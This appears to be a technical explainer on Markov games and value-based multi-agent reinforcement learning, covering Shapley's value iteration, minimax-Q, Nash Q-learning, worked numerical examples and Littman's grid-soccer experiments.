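# Nash Q-learning and other value-based algorithms for finding equilibria in Markov games

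## What is a Markov game, and what counts as solving one?

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who repeatedly act at the same time in a situation that their actions change. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. Four decades later, computer scientists adopted it for multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error alongside other learners. Nash Q-learning is one of a family of algorithms for these games. The algorithms estimate what each combination of actions is worth to each player, then use these estimates to find a way of playing that no player has reason to abandon.

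*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) gives a simplified soccer match as an example of a Markov game. Two players stand on a grid of four squares by five. On every turn, each player chooses one of five moves (a step in one of four directions, or standing still), and the two moves happen in random order. A player who walks into the other loses the ball. The situation at any moment is the two players' positions and who has the ball, and what happens next depends on both players' choices. When a goal is scored, one player gains a point and the other loses one.

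### The model

A Markov game with n players has four ingredients:

- a finite set of states s;
- for each player i, a finite set of actions aᵢ, so that one choice by everybody makes a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that joint action a in state s leads to state s′;
- for each player i, a reward function rᵢ(s, a).

In each round, the players see the current state, choose actions simultaneously, collect their rewards and move to the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the joint action. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, and one with a single state and a single round is a matrix game, which is fully described by a table of payoffs. A game is zero-sum if it has two players and one's gain is always the other's loss, as in the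 soccer match. A general-sum game may have any pattern of rewards.

Two versions of the model are in use, and they differ in how long play lasts. In the first, play never ends, and each player maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Littman interprets γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move. Discounting also solves a problem in some games, which would otherwise have no optimal strategy because a player could always do better by delaying a risky action a little longer.

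In the second version, play is divided into episodes of H steps. Rewards simply add up within each episode, and then the game restarts. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) and *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) both use episodes, which are a natural unit for measuring how much play an algorithm needs.

A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. In the endless version, researchers usually study stationary policies, in which the action probabilities depend only on the current state. In the episodic version, a policy must also depend on the step number, because a player may want to act differently with one move left than with fifty.

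### Values, best responses and exploitability

Suppose that everyone has settled on a policy, and write π for the whole collection. The value Vᵢ(s; π) is the total reward that player i can expect from state s onwards. The Q-function Qᵢ(s, a; π) is the total that player i can expect if the players first take joint action a in state s and follow π afterwards. Each function determines the other:

Qᵢ(s, a; π) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′; π), summing over next states s′

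Vᵢ(s; π) = Σ π(a | s) Qᵢ(s, a; π), summing over joint actions a

In the episodic version, there is no discount factor γ, both functions also depend on the step number, and the value after the last step is zero. The important difference from the single-player case is that a is the joint action of all players. A table of Q-values therefore needs an entry for every joint action in every state, and ten players with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions per state.

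The Q-values at a single state define a matrix game, called the stage game at that state. Littman treats the Q-values as if they were immediate payoffs in a series of unrelated one-shot games, one for each state. This is valid because a correct Q-value already includes future rewards, so a player can consider the present move alone. However, a Q-value is correct only under a particular assumption about how everyone plays later.

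A best response is a policy that earns player i the most when the other players' policies stay fixed. Finding one is a single-player problem. The textbook chapter *Sequential Problems* (2022) explains that averaging the rewards and transitions over the other players' action probabilities leaves an ordinary Markov decision process. A deterministic best response therefore always exists.

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently and each player's policy is a best response to the others' policies, meaning that no player gains by changing only its own. A. M. Fink proved in 1964 that every finite Markov game with discounting has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies.

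Learning algorithms rarely reach an exact equilibrium, so their error is measured by exploitability, the most any player could gain by switching to a best response. Exploitability is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium, and if it is at most ε, they form an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. For zero-sum games, Liu and colleagues instead add the two players' possible gains, which gives a value at most twice as large.

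Players can have low exploitability and still be far from a true equilibrium, though. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a matrix game in which one player picks A or B and the other picks C or D. The payoffs are (100, 100) for A and C, (0, 0) for A and D, (1, 2) for B and C, and (1, 1) for B and D. The only Nash equilibrium is A with C. At B with D, the first player cannot gain by switching and the second can gain only 1, so the exploitability is 1, but each player gets 99 less than at the equilibrium.

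### Equilibria with a shared signal

Two weaker kinds of equilibrium let the players coordinate their random choices. Albrecht and colleagues explain them with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers drive toward each other on a collision course and each may stay on course or leave the road.

| | Second driver stays | Second driver leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver stays** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
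| **First driver leaves** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver stays and gets 7 while the other leaves and gets 2. In the third, each driver stays with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of about 4.67.

A mediator could pick one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tell each driver what to do. A driver told to leave knows that the other is equally likely to stay or leave. Obeying gives an average payoff of 4, and disobeying gives 3.5. A driver told to stay knows that the other will leave, so obeying gives 7 and disobeying gives 6. Both drivers therefore obey, and each has an expected payoff of 5, more than in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

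A correlated equilibrium (CE) is a probability distribution over joint actions. Each player is recommended its part of a joint action drawn from the distribution, and no player can gain by using any rule that replaces the recommended action with another. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) only requires that no player can gain by committing to a fixed action before hearing its recommendation.

CE and CCE differ in rock-paper-scissors but not in Chicken, where each player has only two actions and the two tests amount to the same inequalities. If the mediator in rock-paper-scissors chooses among rock-rock, paper-paper and scissors-scissors with equal probability, the players always draw. A player who opts out before hearing a recommendation faces an opponent who is equally likely to play any of the three actions, so opting out gains nothing and the arrangement is a CCE. It is not a CE, because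 a player told to play rock knows that the opponent was told the same and gains by switching to paper.

Both notions carry over to Markov games, with values in place of payoffs. Jin and colleagues show that in these games every Nash equilibrium is a CE and every CE is a CCE. The practical reason to settle for a CE or a CCE is computation. In a matrix game, either can be found by solving a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints and can be solved quickly. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum matrix game is complete for PPAD, a class of problems for which computer scientists expect no fast general method.

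### Solving a zero-sum matrix game

Two-player zero-sum games escape this difficulty. In matching pennies each player shows heads or tails. The first player (the matcher) wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. Any fixed choice loses to an opponent who anticipates it, so the matcher should ask what it can guarantee. Let p be its probability of showing heads and v the average payoff it wants to secure. The linear program is to make v as large as possible subject to

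p − (1 − p) ≥ v, in case the opponent shows heads

−p + (1 − p) ≥ v, in case the opponent shows tails

0 ≤ p ≤ 1

Adding the first two lines gives 0 ≥ 2v, so v cannot exceed 0, and p = 1/2 achieves v = 0. The general program has the same form, with one probability for each of the player's actions and one inequality for each of the opponent's. The inequalities only need to cover single actions, because a mixture of the opponent's actions cannot give the player a lower expected payoff than the worst action in it.

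The solution is harder to guess when one payoff changes. If the matcher wins 3 when both coins show heads and the other payoffs stay the same, the inequalities become 4p − 1 ≥ v and 1 − 2p ≥ v. The largest possible v is 1/3, reached at p = 1/3. The matcher shows heads only a third of the time, even though heads has the larger prize, because if it showed heads more often, the opponent would answer with tails.

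The number v is the minimax value of the game. The opponent can solve its own linear program for the smallest average loss it can guarantee, and John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that this loss equals v. In a zero-sum game, the minimax solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria, and all of them have the same value. Chicken has no single equilibrium value, since the first driver's payoffs in its three equilibria are 7, 2 and about 4.67. An algorithm that uses the equilibrium value of a stage game can compute it directly in the zero-sum case, but must first choose an equilibrium in the general-sum case. Shapley proved that discounted zero-sum Markov games also have a minimax value at every state.

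### Q-learning for one player

All of this assumes that someone knows the rewards and transition probabilities. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, does without them in the single-player case. The learner keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state and each of its own actions. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it changes that one entry:

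Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′)), with the maximum over next actions a′

The last bracket is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action that currently looks best in the next state. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that with bounded rewards the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1 under two conditions. First, the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that this is a strong condition, but note that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with a weaker one. Second, for each entry of the table, the step sizes must have an infinite sum, and their squares a finite sum. The infinite sum lets the learner recover from any starting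 guess, and the finite sum of squares makes the random noise in the samples die away. A step size of 1/k at the k-th visit meets both requirements. A constant step size doesn't, because its squares have an infinite sum, but programmers often use one anyway because 1/k can be very slow.

The learner can act at random while it fills in the table, as long as it covers every entry. Afterwards it uses the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest entry in each state.

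### Why not run it once for each player?

The obvious extension gives every player its own copy of Q-learning and lets it treat the others as part of the scenery. Nothing in the update rule prevents this. The convergence proof, however, no longer applies. From player i's side the chance of reaching s′ after its own action aᵢ is

Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s), summing over the others' actions a₋ᵢ

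where π₋ᵢ stands for the others' policies. If those stay fixed, player i faces an ordinary Markov decision process and Q-learning finds a best response. If the others are learning too, π₋ᵢ keeps shifting, and the samples that player i averages come from processes that no longer exist. In matching pennies a matcher who has learned that the opponent favours heads will favour heads itself; the opponent then learns to show tails, and the matcher's table is out of date.

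Independent learning can still do well, but nobody can count on it in advance. Albrecht and colleagues ran it on a foraging task in which two players must cooperate to collect an item. It found the optimal joint behaviour sooner than a single central learner did, because each player explored 6 actions per state while the central learner explored 36. They also report an analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010) of an idealised version of independent Q-learning, with vanishingly small steps, in two-player, two-action games. This version reaches a Nash equilibrium in some classes of game and never settles in others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating, it can behave chaotically while earning a higher average reward than the equilibrium gives.

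The second problem would remain even if the learning converged, because a greedy policy is deterministic and some games have only mixed equilibria. In a simple soccer game, Littman trained one Q-learner against a random opponent and another against a copy of itself, for a million steps each. Both then won over 99% of their games against a random player, and the self-trained one won 76.3% against a hand-written strategy. He then froze each policy and trained a new Q-learner to beat it. Both policies won 0% of their games against these challengers, so their earlier win rates had revealed almost nothing about how exploitable they were. Every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence, and the challengers had found it. Littman also trained policies with a minimax calculation in place of the maximum, and these won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their own challengers. Both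 rates are below 50%, so these policies had not fully converged.

Adding randomness to the greedy choice would not fix this, because the table no longer contains the information needed to compute the right mixture. In the uneven matching pennies game, heads and tails are each worth 1/3 to the matcher at equilibrium, and the matcher cannot tell from these two equal values that it should show heads a third of the time. The linear program can compute that probability from the four joint-action payoffs.

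Value-based methods for Markov games start from that observation. They learn Q-values for joint actions, solve the stage game at each state, and take the policy from the solution. In Nash Q-learning, the stage games are general-sum and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. Policy-based methods store the action probabilities and adjust them gradually towards actions that currently yield more reward. *Sequential Problems* describes a version in which a player adds a small multiple of each action's estimated Q-value to that action's probability, then corrects the probabilities so that they sum to one. Policy-based methods may also estimate values, but they never have to solve a stage game.

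## Why does value iteration work in zero-sum games?

A linear program can solve a zero-sum stage game if its Q-values are known. But the Q-values depend on the values of later states, which depend on how the players will act there. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, got around this circularity by starting from arbitrary values and correcting them repeatedly, and the same reasoning yields an algorithm. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit his paper with the first general dynamic model of a game and a proof that the model has a stationary equilibrium.

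### Shapley's algorithm

Write a for the first player's action, b for the second player's, and r(s, a, b) for the first player's reward. The second player receives −r(s, a, b), so a single number V(s) for each state describes the prospects of both. The algorithm starts with any values, such as zero everywhere, and repeats three steps:

1. At every state s, build a matrix game whose entry for actions a and b is r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′), summing over next states s′.
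2. Find the minimax value of each of these games by linear programming.
3. Replace every V(s) with the minimax value found at s.

Bowling and Veloso (2000) point out in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that value iteration for zero-sum games is nearly identical to standard value iteration for single-player decision processes. The only change is that the minimax value replaces the maximum. If the second player has just one action, the two methods coincide.

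*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021) explains the procedure as backward induction. If the values start at zero, the first round gives the correct values for a one-step game. The second round uses those values for the last step, so it gives the correct values for a two-step game. After k rounds, V holds the values of the game cut off after k steps. Discounting multiplies the value of the missing steps by γᵏ, so they matter less as k grows.

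Shapley's original games had no discount factor. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) explains that every joint action in them ends the game with at least some fixed positive probability, and that one minus this probability serves as γ.

### Why the values converge

The proof first shows that changing each entry of a matrix game by at most d changes its minimax value by at most d. Let A and B be two games of the same size whose corresponding entries differ by at most d, and write val(A) and val(B) for their minimax values. The first player's minimax mixture for A earns at least val(A) on average against every action of the opponent. If the player uses the same mixture in B, each payoff is at most d lower, so the mixture earns at least val(A) − d on average. The best mixture for B does at least as well, so val(B) ≥ val(A) − d. Swapping the two games gives val(A) ≥ val(B) − d.

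Now take two sets of state values, V and W, and let D be the largest difference between them at any state. The rewards in their stage games are the same, so the entries for a and b differ by

γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) (V(s′) − W(s′))

The sum is an average of differences of at most D, so the entries differ by at most γD. By the fact about matrix games, the values after one round also differ by at most γD. A round of Shapley's algorithm is therefore a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of values to at most γ times its previous size.

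If the first round changes the values by at most c, the second changes them by at most γc, the third by at most γ²c, and so on. Because γ < 1, these changes have a finite sum, so the values converge to a limit V*, which another round leaves unchanged. Only one set of values has this property, because two such sets at distance D would satisfy D ≤ γD, so D = 0. Value iteration therefore converges to V* from any starting values.

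The players must also be able to secure V*. If the first player uses the minimax mixed strategy of the stage game built from V* in every state, then whatever the opponent does, the expected reward from one step plus γ times the expected V* of the next state is at least V* of the current state. Applying this inequality t times from state s shows that the expected discounted reward over t steps, plus γᵗ times the expected V* of the state then reached, is at least V*(s). The second term goes to zero as t grows, so the first player gets at least V*(s). By the same argument, the second player can hold the first to at most V*(s). Thus V*(s) is the minimax value of the game from state s, and the two stationary policies form a Nash equilibrium. These bounds hold even against an opponent who uses the whole history of play to choose actions.

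Ozdaglar and colleagues note that general-sum games have no counterpart to Shapley's iteration, partly because a general-sum stage game such as Chicken can have several equilibrium values.

### How accurate the result is after k rounds

Each round multiplies the distance from V* by at most γ. If no reward is larger than R in size, no value is larger than R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ). Starting from zero, the error after k rounds is therefore at most

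γᵏ R / (1 − γ)

Value iteration therefore reaches an error of at most ε within ln(R / (ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ) rounds, rounded up. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 70 rounds when γ = 0.9 and 922 when γ = 0.99. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2022) derives the same bound for a related model in which one player moves first. Each round requires solving one linear program per state. *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) warns that convergence is slow when γ is near 1 and says that the Hoffman–Karp algorithm, a form of policy iteration, needs fewer rounds.

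Nobody knows V* in advance, so a program usually stops when a round changes no value by more than a small amount δ. The error can still be much larger than δ, because later rounds could change the values by as much as γδ, γ²δ and so on, which adds up to γδ/(1 − γ), or 99δ when γ = 0.99.

A similar calculation bounds the exploitability of the policies. Suppose that the players stop with values V, that one more round would turn V into V′, and that this round would change no value by more than δ. Both players solve the stage games built from V and use the solutions from then on. Consider the first player's expected total in three cases:

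- both players keep to these policies;
- the second player switches to a best response;
- the first player switches to a best response.

Each total is the limit of an iteration like Shapley's in which one or both players' mixtures stay fixed. Each of these iterations is also a contraction by γ. Each also turns V into V′ in its first round, because the fixed mixtures are minimax solutions of the stage games built from V. All three totals therefore lie within γδ/(1 − γ) of V′. Any two of them differ by at most twice that, so

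exploitability ≤ 2γδ / (1 − γ)

Lagoudakis and Parr (2013), in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, proved a bound of the same form for the gap between the value of the game and what a player's policy guarantees, adapting it from the single-player case. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.18. They call such results "more motivational than practical", since nobody can compute δ in a game with very many states.

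### A game with one state

A small example shows the algorithm at work. The game has one state, two actions for each player, and γ = 0.5. If both players choose the first action, the first player wins 1 and play continues. If both choose the second, the first player wins 1 and play ends. If they choose differently, the first player wins nothing and play ends. With v as the current value of the state, the stage game is:

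| | Opponent plays first action | Opponent plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays first action** | 1 + 0.5v | 0 |
| **Player plays second action** | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the player's probability of using the first action. The player earns p(1 + 0.5v) on average if the opponent uses the first action and 1 − p if it uses the second. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, which gives p = 1/(2 + 0.5v). The minimax value is then 1 − p, so each round replaces v with

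(1 + 0.5v) / (2 + 0.5v)

| Round | v | Actual error | Error allowed by the contraction bound | p in the stage game built from v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5616 | 0.5616 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0616 | 0.2808 | 0.4444 |
| 2 | 0.5556 | 0.0060 | 0.1404 | 0.4390 |
| 3 | 0.5610 | 0.0006 | 0.0702 | 0.4385 |
| 4 | 0.5615 | 0.0001 | 0.0351 | 0.4385 |

At the limit, another round of value iteration leaves v unchanged, so v = (1 + 0.5v)/(2 + 0.5v). This simplifies to v² + 3v − 2 = 0, whose positive solution is (√17 − 3)/2, or about 0.5616. Each player uses the first action with probability about 0.438. As in uneven matching pennies, both players choose the action with the more valuable match less than half the time.

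The error shrinks about tenfold per round, which is faster than the halving guaranteed by the proof. That bound must hold even for a game that always continues. Here play continues only if both players choose the first action, which happens at equilibrium with probability 0.438², or about 0.19. Each round multiplies an error in v by both this probability and 0.5, which is a factor of about 0.096.

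The exploitability bound is also conservative. If the players stop at v = 0.5, each uses the first action with probability 4/9. The next round would change v by 0.0556, so the bound is 0.111. The actual exploitability is about 0.0098, which is how much the first player could gain by always choosing the first action.

The payoffs and γ are rational, but the value of this game involves √17, which is irrational. In a matrix game or a single-player decision process, rational data always give a rational value. Adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing rational numbers gives only rational numbers, so no finite sequence of these operations computes the value of this game exactly. In a survey of algorithms for stochastic games, Raghavan treats the games that can be solved in a finite number of arithmetic steps as a special group.

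### Minimax-Q: the same iteration from samples

Shapley's algorithm requires the rewards and transition probabilities. Minimax-Q, which Littman introduced in 1994, learns from play instead. It applies Shapley's iteration to Q-values. In that form, as Ozdaglar and colleagues write it, a round replaces every Q(s, a, b) with

r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) val Q(s′)

where val Q(s′) is the minimax value of the stage game whose payoffs are the current Q-values at s′. The contraction proof works here as well. Minimax-Q replaces the sum with whatever next state actually occurs. After the players take actions a and b in state s, the first player receives r and the game moves to s′, the learner changes one entry:

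Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α (r + γ val Q(s′))

This is the ordinary Q-learning update with the minimax value in place of the maximum. The learner takes its policy from the same linear program, but with some fixed probability it picks a random action instead to keep exploring.

Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, proved that the table converges to the correct Q-values with probability 1. Their theorem separates sampling noise from errors in the learner's own estimates. If the learner knew the correct value of every next state, each entry would be a running average of independent samples with the correct mean, and Robbins and Monro (1951) showed that such averages converge if the step sizes shrink suitably. The learner instead has to estimate the next state's value from its table. But if no entry in the table is wrong by more than D, the minimax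 value of the next state is wrong by at most D, and discounting reduces this to γD. An update with step size α gives the entry's old error weight 1 − α and adds at most αγD, so apart from noise, the new error is at most (1 − α(1 − γ))D. If the learner keeps updating every entry, the bound on the largest error falls towards zero.

The conditions, including those on step sizes, are the same as for single-player Q-learning, except that the players must try every joint action in every state infinitely often. The theorem also covers other ways of summarising the next state's values, provided that the summary never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. The maximum, minimum, mean and median meet this requirement, but a Boltzmann-weighted average, which gives exponentially more weight to better actions, does not. *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning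 Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999) extends the analysis.

Bowling and Veloso stress that the opponent need not converge, as long as it keeps trying all its actions. This is a major advantage over independent Q-learning, and it arises because the table includes the opponent's action b. The opponent's behaviour affects how often the learner updates each entry, but not the average of the samples that go into it. But if the opponent never uses a certain action, the entries for that action keep their starting values, and the learned policy may be wrong.

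According to the supplement to *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, minimax-Q also requires the learner to see the opponent's actions, know that the game is zero-sum, and solve a linear program at every step. Littman suggested that approximate solutions might be enough, since the programs change slowly. Turn-based games, such as checkers or backgammon, don't require a linear program, because the value is a maximum over one player's actions of a minimum over the other's.

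The 1996 theorem does not specify how much play is needed. Later results, such as those for optimistic Nash value iteration, give explicit counts. For one variant of minimax-Q, *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) gives a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the error, so halving the error takes up to four times as many samples.

### The soccer experiment

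Littman tested minimax-Q on his grid version of soccer, with γ = 0.9. In one position he describes, a defender can block the attacker forever if the attacker always makes the same move. The attacker can only be sure of an opening by choosing at random between standing still and stepping south.

In this experiment, Littman trained the two Q-learners that won no games against their challengers, along with two minimax-Q learners. For each algorithm, he trained one learner against a random opponent and the other against a separate learner of the same design. All four learners picked a random action 20% of the time. He then played each resulting policy for 100,000 steps against the random player, a hand-written player with simple rules for scoring and blocking, and the policy's own challenger. Each step had a 10% chance of ending the game in a draw, to imitate discounting. The table gives the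 share of completed games that each policy won, with the number of completed games in brackets.

| Policy | Against random player | Against hand-written player | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random | 99.3% (6,500) | 48.1% (4,300) | 35.0% (4,300) |
| Minimax-Q, trained against itself | 99.3% (7,200) | 53.7% (5,300) | 37.5% (4,400) |
| Q-learning, trained against random | 99.4% (11,300) | 26.1% (14,300) | 0.0% (5,500) |
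| Q-learning, trained against itself | 99.5% (8,600) | 76.3% (3,300) | 0.0% (1,200) |

The challenger column comes closest to measuring exploitability. Both minimax-Q policies did worse than break even, and their true worst-case results may be somewhat lower, because a challenger that has not fully learned its best response makes a policy look safer than it is.

The results against the hand-written player are less informative. Littman examined the two Q-learning policies and found that the self-trained one happened to have a perfect defence against this player. He thought a slightly different opponent would have reversed the two policies' results.

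The difference between the two minimax-Q policies is a further sign that a million steps were too few, because the training opponent should make no difference at convergence. The table's size may explain why it still did. There are 760 ways to place two players on different squares and give one the ball. With 25 joint actions in each situation, the table has 19,000 entries, so the average entry received only about 53 updates. Littman also reduced the step size by a constant factor at every step, from 1 at the start to 0.01 at the end. Step sizes that shrink this way have a finite sum, so the convergence theorem would not apply to this schedule however long training lasted.

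### Does minimax-Q play too safe?

Minimax-Q looks for the policy with the best worst-case expected payoff, regardless of who the opponent is. In rock-paper-scissors, that policy chooses each action a third of the time. Against someone who always plays rock, it only breaks even on average, although playing paper would win every round. Bowling and Veloso give this inability to exploit a limited opponent as one reason to consider methods that adapt to the other player.

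The soccer results show roughly how much a safe policy gives up against a weak opponent. Against the random player, the Q-learner trained on that opponent won about 11,200 games in 100,000 steps, while the minimax-Q policy with the same training won about 6,450. Some of that gap may come from incomplete learning. The minimax-Q policy still won 99.3% of its completed games, so a safe policy can beat a weak player soundly. It profits automatically whenever the opponent picks an action that does worse than the equilibrium actions against the minimax mixture. It gains nothing when the opponent uses the equilibrium actions in the wrong proportions, which is the only possible mistake in rock-paper-scissors.

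Littman granted that a player who keeps adapting may not need a minimax guarantee, but he argued that an opponent can trick such a player into learning a poor policy and then exploit that policy. He did not demonstrate this and suggested searching for such an opponent as future research.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2003) argues that AI researchers should look for the learning strategy that does best against a given class of opponents, whether or not it leads to an equilibrium. I think this is the better goal when a designer knows who the opponents will be, but minimax-Q doesn't require that knowledge.

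Even these critics accept that the minimax policy is a guide to how a player should act in a way that a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is not. A player who follows the minimax policy keeps its guarantee whatever the opponent does, whereas a player's strategy in a general-sum equilibrium is a best response only if the others play their equilibrium strategies.

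## How does Nash Q-learning work, and what did its first experiments show?

Minimax-Q needs only one table because a zero-sum opponent's rewards are the learner's own with the sign reversed. In a general-sum game, a learner can't infer the other players' rewards from its own, so its own rewards aren't enough to predict how they will act. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Wellman (1998) proposed Nash Q-learning, in which each learner keeps a table for every player and fills in the others' tables from the rewards it sees them receive. They followed this paper with *Experimental Results on Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2000) and a longer journal article, *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2003).

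### The algorithm

Hu (1998), in *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information*, describes the version for two players. The learner doesn't know either player's reward function at the start. It keeps one table of its own Q-values and one of the other player's, both with an entry for every state and joint action. Each step of play then goes as follows:

1. Both players act in state s. The learner observes the joint action a, both rewards and the next state s′.
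2. It treats the two tables' entries at s′ as the payoffs of a stage game and computes a Nash equilibrium of that game.
3. It changes one entry in each player's table:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α (rᵢ + γ Nashᵢ Q(s′))

Here Nashᵢ Q(s′) is player i's expected payoff in the equilibrium from step 2. With n players, the learner keeps n tables and uses the same rule. With one player, the equilibrium payoff is the largest Q-value in s′, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the method then reduces to ordinary Q-learning. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the minimax value, so the update is the same as in minimax-Q.

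Each learner therefore also does the other players' calculations. If all of them start from the same tables, see the same actions and rewards, and compute equilibria by the same deterministic procedure, their tables stay identical. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (Zehfroosh and Tanner, 2020) presents a later variant of the algorithm that relies on this. Keeping the tables identical requires every player to see every other player's rewards, which is a strong assumption when the players are competitors.

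### One update in numbers

Suppose that the game has just moved to s′, where the two tables hold these values (the first player's comes first in each cell):

| | Second player: left | Second player: right |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: top** | 4, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **First player: bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 0 |

No pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium here, because one player can always do better by switching. The Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964 is the usual way to find a mixed equilibrium in a two-player game. It uses the fact that two mixtures form an equilibrium exactly when each action is either unused by its player or a best response to the other player's mixture.

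The algorithm starts with no action in use, so every action passes the test. It then picks one action, say top, and temporarily lets it fail. The first player begins to use top. The second player's best response to top is right, so right comes into use. The first player's best response to right is bottom, so bottom comes into use too. Its share grows until top and bottom are equally likely, at which point left is as good as right for the second player. Left then comes into use, and its probability grows to 0.4, at which point top is again a best response. Every action now passes the test, so the algorithm stops.

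In larger games, a step may also remove an action from use. Without ties, each step leaves only one way to continue and the path never returns to an earlier position, so it must end at an equilibrium.

At this equilibrium the first player expects 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and the second expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. Suppose that the entries for the joint action just taken were 3 and 2, that the players received rewards of 1 and 0, and that γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The updates are:

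first player: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 1.6) = 2.944

second player: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 1.5) = 1.935

The first player's mixture depends only on the second player's payoffs, because it is chosen to make left and right equally good for the second player. It does not protect the first player's own payoff, which would average only 1 under the even mixture if the second player always chose right. The minimax mixture, which uses top a fifth of the time, would guarantee the first player an average of 1.6.

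When the stage game has several equilibria, the update depends on which one is used. Suppose the game at s′ were Chicken and both drivers had just received a reward of 1. The first driver's new estimate would be 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 in the equilibrium where it stays on course and the other leaves, 2.8 in the reverse case, and 5.2 in the mixed equilibrium. If each learner assumed the equilibrium it liked best, each would record 7.3 for itself and 2.8 for the other. Their tables would no longer agree, and when they reached s′, both would stay on course and crash.

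### Why the fixed point is an equilibrium of the whole game

Suppose that the tables have settled, so that every entry equals the average of its new estimates:

Qᵢ\*(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Nashᵢ Q\*(s′), summing over next states s′

Tables with this property are called equilibrium Q-functions. Let π be the policies that play the selected stage-game equilibrium in every state, and let vᵢ(s) denote Nashᵢ Q\*(s). We claim that π is a Nash equilibrium of the Markov game.

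First, vᵢ(s) is player i's expected discounted total reward from state s when everyone follows π. By the equation above, vᵢ(s) equals the expected reward from one step under π plus γ times the expected vᵢ of the next state. For fixed policies, the right-hand side is a contraction in vᵢ, so the true expected totals are the only values that satisfy the equation.

If the other players follow π, player i faces an ordinary Markov decision process. In the stage game at s, no action earns player i more than vᵢ(s) against the others' mixed strategies, because those strategies are part of an equilibrium. So vᵢ(s) is the maximum, over player i's actions, of the expected reward plus γ times the expected vᵢ of the next state. Only the optimal values of the decision process satisfy this condition in every state. Therefore no policy earns player i more than vᵢ(s), and π is an equilibrium of the Markov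 game.

Conversely, if a set of stationary policies is an equilibrium from every state, its Q-functions satisfy the equation, provided that the equilibrium selector picks those policies' mixtures in each stage game. Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida (2023) point out in *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games* that a different selector leads to different Q-functions, so a game can have several correct sets of Q-tables.

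None of this shows that learning reaches a fixed point. Medhin and colleagues say that, outside special cases, general-sum games have no easily identified contraction like Shapley's. Hu and Wellman's 1998 convergence proof relied on a lemma stating that their update was a contraction, but *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gives a counterexample to that lemma. Hu and Wellman's 2003 article proves convergence only under restrictions on the stage games that arise during learning.

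### What it costs

With n players, k actions each and |S| states, every learner stores n × |S| × kⁿ numbers. For Littman's soccer game, that would be 38,000 numbers, twice as many as minimax-Q stores.

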